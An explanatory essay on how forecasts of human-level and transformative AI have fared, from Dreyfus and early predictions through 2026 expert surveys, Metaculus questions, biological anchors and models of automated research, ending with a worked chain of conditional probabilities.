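| Memorising by association, word-by-word translation | can be programmed |
| Games and problems with exact rules and manageable searches, such as draughts | can be programmed |
| Chess, Go and difficult mathematical proofs | only to a small extent |
| Ordinary language, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | cannot be programmed |

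He thought that the field was already close to the boundary of what digital computers could do.

Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, wrote a furious reply. In a draft memo titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one program as proof that no program could succeed. He also pointed out that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better, and that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while the paper was in press.

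Papert also defended Simon's honesty. Dreyfus had accused Simon of staying silent about the poor results in chess and then publishing an article in October 1962 that made the championship seem close. Papert replied that the article described experiments with human players, and that four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon published a frank account of how mediocre the programs were. Simon's forecast was wrong, but this evidence suggests he was not hiding the difficulties.

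Dreyfus was right about AI's near-term prospects. By the mid-1970s, most AI researchers had accepted that their schedules had been far too optimistic. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Papert was right to dispute the limit Dreyfus placed on digital computers. Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat the best human players at chess and Go, which Dreyfus thought could barely be programmed, and language models running on digital computers now handle everyday language.

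Muehlhauser suggests that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one that follows explicit rules, in the 1960s style. On that reading, Dreyfus was closer to the truth, because the neural networks that succeeded learn from examples. But he wrote that progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", whereas researchers needed a different kind of program and far more computing power.

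### A study of 95 predictions

Famous failures are a biased sample because people remember the boldest claims. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) therefore examined a larger collection. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

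The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. But more than a third of the predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years after they were made (21 of the 62 by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts). One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too distant to embarrass anyone soon. Twenty and twenty-five are also round numbers, which people tend to choose when unsure.

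Armstrong and Sotala found no visible difference between the forecasts of experts and non-experts. They concluded that expertise adds nothing to these forecasts, and research on expert judgement suggests why. Experts do well when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts the first human-level machine gets no such feedback. But the forecasts could also be similar because journalists often get their dates from experts, in which case the two groups would agree however accurate the experts were.

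They also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. This similarity shows that forecasters had not changed their habits, but it does not show that the later dates would fail too. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction with an earlier date had failed, however good the reasoning behind it.

The collection also allowed a test of the Maes–Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly formulated in 2007 and named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, people predict that a technology they want will arrive at the last moment they could still live to see it. In 1993 Maes had compared the dates her colleagues predicted for copying a mind onto a computer with the years they would turn seventy, and found that the two matched.

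Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for 55 of the forecasters. Only 12 of them, or 22 per cent, had predicted AI within five years of their expected death, so the strict version of the Maes-Garreau law failed. The looser suspicion that people prefer dates within their own lifetime is harder to test, because a forecaster aged 40 who always says "in twenty years" will usually fit it without thinking about death.

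The sample is also biased. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from a later version of the collection and found that 46 came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. Researchers with other contacts might have found a different pattern.

An early survey also shows that many experts were less optimistic. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. The first group was wrong, and so was most or all of the second, whose period ended in 2022. The largest group could still be right, though people rarely quote its estimate.

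Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which needs only more work and money, from insight, which needs a new idea. They use the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how hard insights are to predict, since mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a major problem. Forecasters who derive a date for AI from Moore's law assume that grind is enough, and Armstrong and Sotala found that these forecasters often gave no argument for this.

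### Do past failures count against the next date?

A record of missed dates does not show that the next date will fail, because guesses that come too early fail whether or not the event eventually happens. Sceptics sometimes argue that the next date for human-level AI will fail because every past one has. People could have made the same argument about chess computers until one beat Kasparov.

A missed date also doesn't show that the predicted event is impossible. Showing that requires a reason why it can't happen. Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. The alchemists failed because chemical reactions can't change one element into another, but physicists later found that nuclear reactions can. The alchemists' failure was therefore strong evidence against their methods but much weaker evidence against their goal.

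The early failures also look more like one large mistake than a long series of separate ones. Simon, Minsky and McCarthy belonged to one small community and shared its assumptions, so their forecasts failed together. Muehlhauser found that human-level AI was mostly a theme of the first wave of enthusiasm, from 1956 to about 1973. The second wave, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that reproduced specialists' decisions in narrow fields. He knew of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

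The effect that seven decades without success should have on the probability for the next decade depends on what one believed at the start. Suppose someone in 1956 gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each of the next eight decades, and a 20 per cent chance of arriving later or never. After seven decades without it, only the last 10 per cent and the 20 per cent for "later or never" remain. The chance for the eighth decade therefore rises from 10 per cent to 10 out of 30, or 33 per cent.

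Suppose someone else believed the chance of success was the same in every decade but had no idea how large it was. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that success will come in the next decade after n decades of failure.

| Decades without success | Chance in the next decade, first person | Chance in the next decade, second person |
|---|---|---|
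| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 11% | 33% |
| 3 | 14% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 14% |
| 7 | 33% | 11% |

The same history leads the first person to expect AI sooner, while the second expects it less. The first person also becomes more doubtful that it will come within the eight decades, since the chance of "later or never" rises from 20 to 67 per cent. Neither calculation includes what machines can do now, which is usually much better evidence than the number of years elapsed.

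The failed forecasts are weaker evidence about AI than people think. If ten experts predicted AI for 1978, their failure shows only that AI hadn't arrived by then, which we would know without the forecasts. Their failure is better evidence of how far to trust people who reason as they did. Suppose the head of an AI company gives a 50 per cent chance of AI in the next decade, and the second person in the table, starting from 11 per cent, gives that opinion a quarter of the weight. The combined estimate is about 21 per cent. If the record of such forecasts is so bad that the opinion deserves no weight, the estimate returns to 11 per cent rather than falling to zero.

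## How have recent forecasts fared, and how should transformative AI be forecast?

Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. But some forecasts made since 2016 predicted events much too early, and the wording of a question can move the predicted date by decades. The most useful way to forecast transformative AI is to break it into measurable events and estimate the probability of each given the ones before it.

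### Todd's review of eighteen months

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who allowed six to 18 months for whatever these leaders promised in six would have done fairly well.

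Todd scored his own forecasts too. In August 2025 he joined *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, a project that surveys experts and the public every month. One of its questions was about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd expected AI to solve 32 per cent of them by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. The table gives this and other forecasts from his review.

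| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
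| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution 28 years before that. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that researchers in the previous year's survey had expected such a result in 27 years, or about 2050. The estimate therefore moved later between the two surveys, even though the models were improving.

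Todd gave the event a 7 per cent chance of happening by December 2027. He recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread low scores. On a benchmark where scores double at regular intervals, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as going from 10 to 20 per cent, so a model with a very low score may be only a few doublings from scoring well.

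Many forecasters doubted that the faster trend would last, so their misses on different benchmarks partly reflect the same mistake. The failed forecasts in the review are therefore weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of independent errors would be. If progress slowed in 2027, forecasters who had learned to always predict faster progress would overestimate it.

Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. That matters more for transformative AI than any benchmark. AI can improve at mathematics much faster than it changes the economy.

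### Forecasts that came too early

Other groups did better than the LEAP forecasters on some of the same tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result 72.6 per cent. The survey's one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62 per cent and the result 82 per cent. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was lower than this group's, even though he made it later and for a date a year further away, so who makes a forecast can matter as much as when they make it.

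Some people expected faster AI progress in 2025 than occurred. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought it plausible that by August AI would complete eight-hour software tasks half the time. Progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jump. Cautious forecasters would have looked much better in a review written then than in one written in October 2026.

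The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, overestimated the pace of progress on most measures but underestimated revenue. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July they raised their estimate to about 75 per cent, and Todd puts it at 70 to 90 per cent. These are good results for such a bold scenario, although its own writers did the first grading.

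Individual predictions by famous people have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among the five it has settled, a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It marks these four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
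- Elon Musk forecast AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025.

The site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20 per cent success rate doesn't describe forecasters in general. The misses also differ greatly in size. AI wrote more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's new code by May 2026, so Amodei's prediction about his own company was roughly a year early, whereas radiologists were still working long after the date Hinton gave.

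The record from before 2024 is also mixed. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when machines would reach 32 milestones. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their predictions "just right" overall, while the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Both can be correct, because experts could be right on average across 32 very different tasks and still misjudge language models, which soon became the most important technology.

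Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90 per cent confident would contain the answer. Anyone unsure could have answered "0 to 100 per cent" on a question about how well AI would do in a programming contest, but the ranges people gave were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right.

### How wording moves the date

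Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest surveys of AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results. Grace and her colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers implied a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked other researchers the same question about every occupation, and those answers implied a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

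This 69-year difference is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, so laws and customers' preferences can't explain the gap. The researchers may have pictured a list of separate skills when asked about tasks, and a whole surgeon or head teacher when asked about occupations. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that earlier surveys had produced the same pattern.

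The answers also change quickly. The date for every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. In the year after ChatGPT appeared, that date moved 13 years earlier and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Experts in an earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, so experts' dates have not simply become earlier with each survey.

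Grace's team also varied the form of the question. As AI Impacts explains, some researchers named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others gave its probability by a given year. The answers to the two forms should agree but often don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

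The forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the questions about tasks and occupations and reports that the median expert sees a 20 per cent chance of AI being able to do everything by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. The same organisation has also reported a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

A forecast can be misread if the question behind it is badly described. The experts on the LEAP panel estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The LEAP report originally presented their answer, 23 per cent, as the probability of rapid progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. If every expert were certain that exactly 23 panellists in 100 would choose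 "rapid", the average answer would be 23 per cent, but the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

Forecasting websites write detailed resolution criteria to avoid such confusion. Metaculus has two main questions about general AI. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must, among other tasks, solve the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam from pictures, explore all 24 rooms of the old video game Montezuma's Revenge and explain its actions. The "general AI" question is stricter. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, the system must pass a two-hour test in which judges use text, images and audio to try to identify it as a machine. The system must also control a robot that assembles a complicated model car.

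| Date of the estimate | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| Early 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |

The 2020 and 2023 estimates come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the February 2025 estimate from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the March 2026 estimate from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. Between February and October 2025, the median for general AI moved three years further away while, according to Todd, almost everyone was underestimating AI.

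Small details in the criteria can decide the date. One bettor on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because the criteria required playing Montezuma's Revenge and using a single system. A company might have little reason to make its best model play a 1984 video game, however capable the model was. Even the stricter criteria in Metaculus' strong AGI question may not describe what people mean by AGI. Bettors in a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76 per cent chance that the market's creator would not consider the first system to meet those criteria general enough.

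Forecasts on separate questions can also be inconsistent. In October 2025, the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) had a median of 17 October 2027, while forecasters on a related question expected superintelligence 32.8 months after weakly general AI. That puts superintelligence in July 2030, almost three years before Metaculus's date for general AI. Medians can't strictly be added, and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 for general AI. Still, the forecasts make little sense together.

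Unlike these questions, some claims about AGI come without criteria. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, by contrast, has put AGI two to three years away, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026), and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for recognising it. Hassabis and Huang may disagree about what the models can do, or only about what "AGI" means.

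### Extrapolating scores and comparing computers with brains

The simplest way to forecast AI is to extend a trend in what it can do. Like Kurzweil's forecast, this method assumes that a past trend will continue, but it avoids his step from computing power to intelligence because a benchmark measures performance directly. It is hard to choose the score that matters. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace human programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough.

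They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Since an uplift of 1 means no help, they estimate how quickly the excess over 1 doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today, successive doublings of the excess bring uplift to 2, 3, 5 and 9. Uplift is closer to the event they want to predict, but extrapolating it depends on knowing its present value, which engineers have misjudged before.

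Another method compares the computation needed to train an AI system with the computation done by brains. Ajeya Cotra developed the best-known version in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra began, like Kurzweil, with an estimate of the brain's speed, about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. She used it to forecast when someone could afford to train a system as capable as a brain, whereas Kurzweil had forecast when a computer could run as fast as one.

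Cotra considered several possible amounts of computation for training. At the low end, a machine might need only as much as a person's brain performs while growing up. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at 10¹⁵ calculations per second that is 10²⁴. At the high end, it might need as much as all the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹, more than 56 doublings higher. Cotra gave each possibility a probability, projected spending, improvements in algorithms and the price of computing, and combined the results into a distribution. Epoch AI gives the distribution's median as 2052.

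Cotra's argument improves on Kurzweil's, which added about ten years for software without a calculation. Cotra instead treated software as something that more training could supply. This assumes that existing training methods would work with enough computation. If those methods lack an essential idea, estimating when training will become affordable does not establish when transformative AI will arrive.

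The forecast is also very sensitive to growth rates, and much less so to small errors in the estimate for the brain. If the combined effect of cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms doubles twice as often as Cotra assumed, the 32-year wait from 2020 to 2052 shrinks to 16 years, which moves the date to 2036 without any change in the brain estimate.

The AI Futures Model keeps part of this approach but no longer relies on the brain. It tracks "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. Lifland and colleagues use time horizons, uplift or company revenue to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to automate coding. Unlike an estimate based on evolution, theirs can improve as new models appear.

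### Models of automated research

Models of automated research come closest to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, because in them each advance helps to produce the next. Kurzweil concluded that acceleration must follow, whereas in these models it depends on quantities such as the returns to research, which might be too low.

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast shows how strongly new evidence affects such models. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and the project calculates from this that AI was making progress there about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even the fastest version of the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that speed-up in November.

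The project's forecasters therefore changed their dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress down. This is defined roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article in the magazine Defense One, reported similar views that superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

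Lifland and colleagues tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of staff's own estimates of their productivity | mid-2028 |

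The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four forecasts rely heavily on data from Anthropic and two use METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, and if the true figure is near the bottom of that range, the earliest dates lose most of their support. The forecasters were right to respond to surprising evidence, but a single assessment changed their forecasts so much that a later one could reverse the change.

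The forecast event is also hard to observe. No company is likely to face a choice between dismissing all its researchers and giving up AI, so someone would have to judge which the company would prefer. The forecast is conditional on there being no deliberate slowdown, so if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, people may disagree about whether the forecast failed or a slowdown meant it no longer applied.

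### Expert judgement and base rates

Experts can weigh evidence that no equation includes, such as a new training method or a shortage of chips. Their forecasts needn't depend on Kurzweil's assumptions, but an expert who has read Kurzweil, Cotra and the AI Futures Project may be repeating their conclusions. In Epoch AI's comparison, Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a median date of 2043 for AGI. Epoch AI noticed that judgement-based forecasts tended to agree with detailed models such as Cotra's, though they often gave earlier dates.

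Experts also disagree widely. In a 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less. Averaging these estimates hides the disagreement, so a forecaster should find out which assumption divides the two groups.

Some forecasters use a base rate, which is how often similar efforts have succeeded in the past. They don't need a growth curve or an estimate of the brain's computing power, so they avoid Kurzweil's assumptions more completely than other forecasters do. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which Epoch AI rated highest among these approaches, gave a median date after 2100.

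Laplace's rule shows why the dates are so late. After seven decades without human-level AI, the rule gives a chance of 8/9 that the next decade will also pass without it, then 9/10 for the decade after that, then 10/11, and so on. The product over eight decades is 8/16, or one half, so the median is 80 years away, in about 2106.

The rule doesn't account for what machines can already do, so a base rate is a sensible starting point when there is little other evidence but inadequate on its own when there is a lot. Base rates work better for questions about slow systems with long records, such as how fast countries build power stations.

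### A chain of events instead of a singularity

Each method is good at predicting different things, so a forecaster can divide the road to transformative AI into steps and use whichever method suits each one. Here is a chain that ends in 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity:

1. By the end of 2030, an AI company's systems work for a year without human researchers and improve the efficiency of its AI as much as the staff did in the previous year, using the same computing power.
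2. Within the next two years, still with the same number of chips, efficiency starts to double at least twice as often.
3. By the end of 2035, AI systems do as well as hired experts at nine-tenths of the desk jobs on a list fixed in 2026.
4. By the end of 2045, the world uses at least 30 per cent more energy in one year than in any earlier year.

The last step adapts a Metaculus question by Matthew Barnett, which *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* calls a particularly clean way to define transformative AI. World energy use normally rises by only a few per cent a year, so a jump of 30 per cent would mean something extraordinary had happened. The test is imperfect because AI might transform medicine and science without using much more energy, or new power stations might take decades to catch up with what AI could do.

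The probabilities below are invented to show the method. Step 1 has a 70 per cent chance. Step 2 is the disputed one, so its starting estimate is 50 per cent. If both happen, step 3 has a 90 per cent chance, and if step 3 also happens, step 4 has a 50 per cent chance. The chance that all four happen is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 16 per cent.

AI could also transform the world without passing through every step, so the estimate should include those other paths. If AI automates research but progress doesn't accelerate, step 3 might still have a 60 per cent chance, and step 4 a 20 per cent chance after that, which adds 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 4 per cent. If AI has not automated research by 2030, step 3 might have a 30 per cent chance and step 4 again 20 per cent, which adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 2 per cent. These bring the total to 22 per cent, if we ignore the possibility that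 energy use jumps without step 3.

Suppose the estimates for the other steps stay the same and only the disputed one, acceleration, changes. Someone who expects research to run short of computing power for experiments might give it a 10 per cent chance, while someone who expects better algorithms to keep making it possible to run more artificial researchers might give it 90 per cent.

| Chance of acceleration (step 2) | All four steps happen | Research automated, no acceleration, but steps 3 and 4 happen | Research not automated by 2030, but steps 3 and 4 happen | Total chance of the energy jump |
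|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 13% |
| 50% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 22% |
| 90% | 28% | 1% | 2% | 31% |

The chance that all four steps happen rises ninefold from the first row to the last, but the total rises only about two and a half times. People who disagree completely about an intelligence explosion can therefore agree more than they think about whether AI will transform the world. A forecaster who multiplied only the probabilities of the four steps would miss this and usually underestimate the probability of transformative AI.

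Forecasters can also test the chain long before 2045, which makes it more useful than a single date. With the middle set of numbers, the total rises to about 29 per cent if step 1 happens by the end of 2030 and falls to 6 per cent if it doesn't. Forecasters can then score each other with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If progress accelerates, the person who said 90 per cent scores 0.01 and the person who said 10 per cent scores 0.81. One result wouldn't prove that either was a good forecaster, but results from a series of such steps would begin to show it.

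Conditional probabilities are hard to judge, and nobody can score the forecast for step 2 if step 1 never happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. In the summer 2026 tournament described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. A year earlier the professionals had won clearly. AI could therefore supply second opinions on every step of a chain, but its record so far comes from questions that resolve within months, and the last step here takes up to 19 years.
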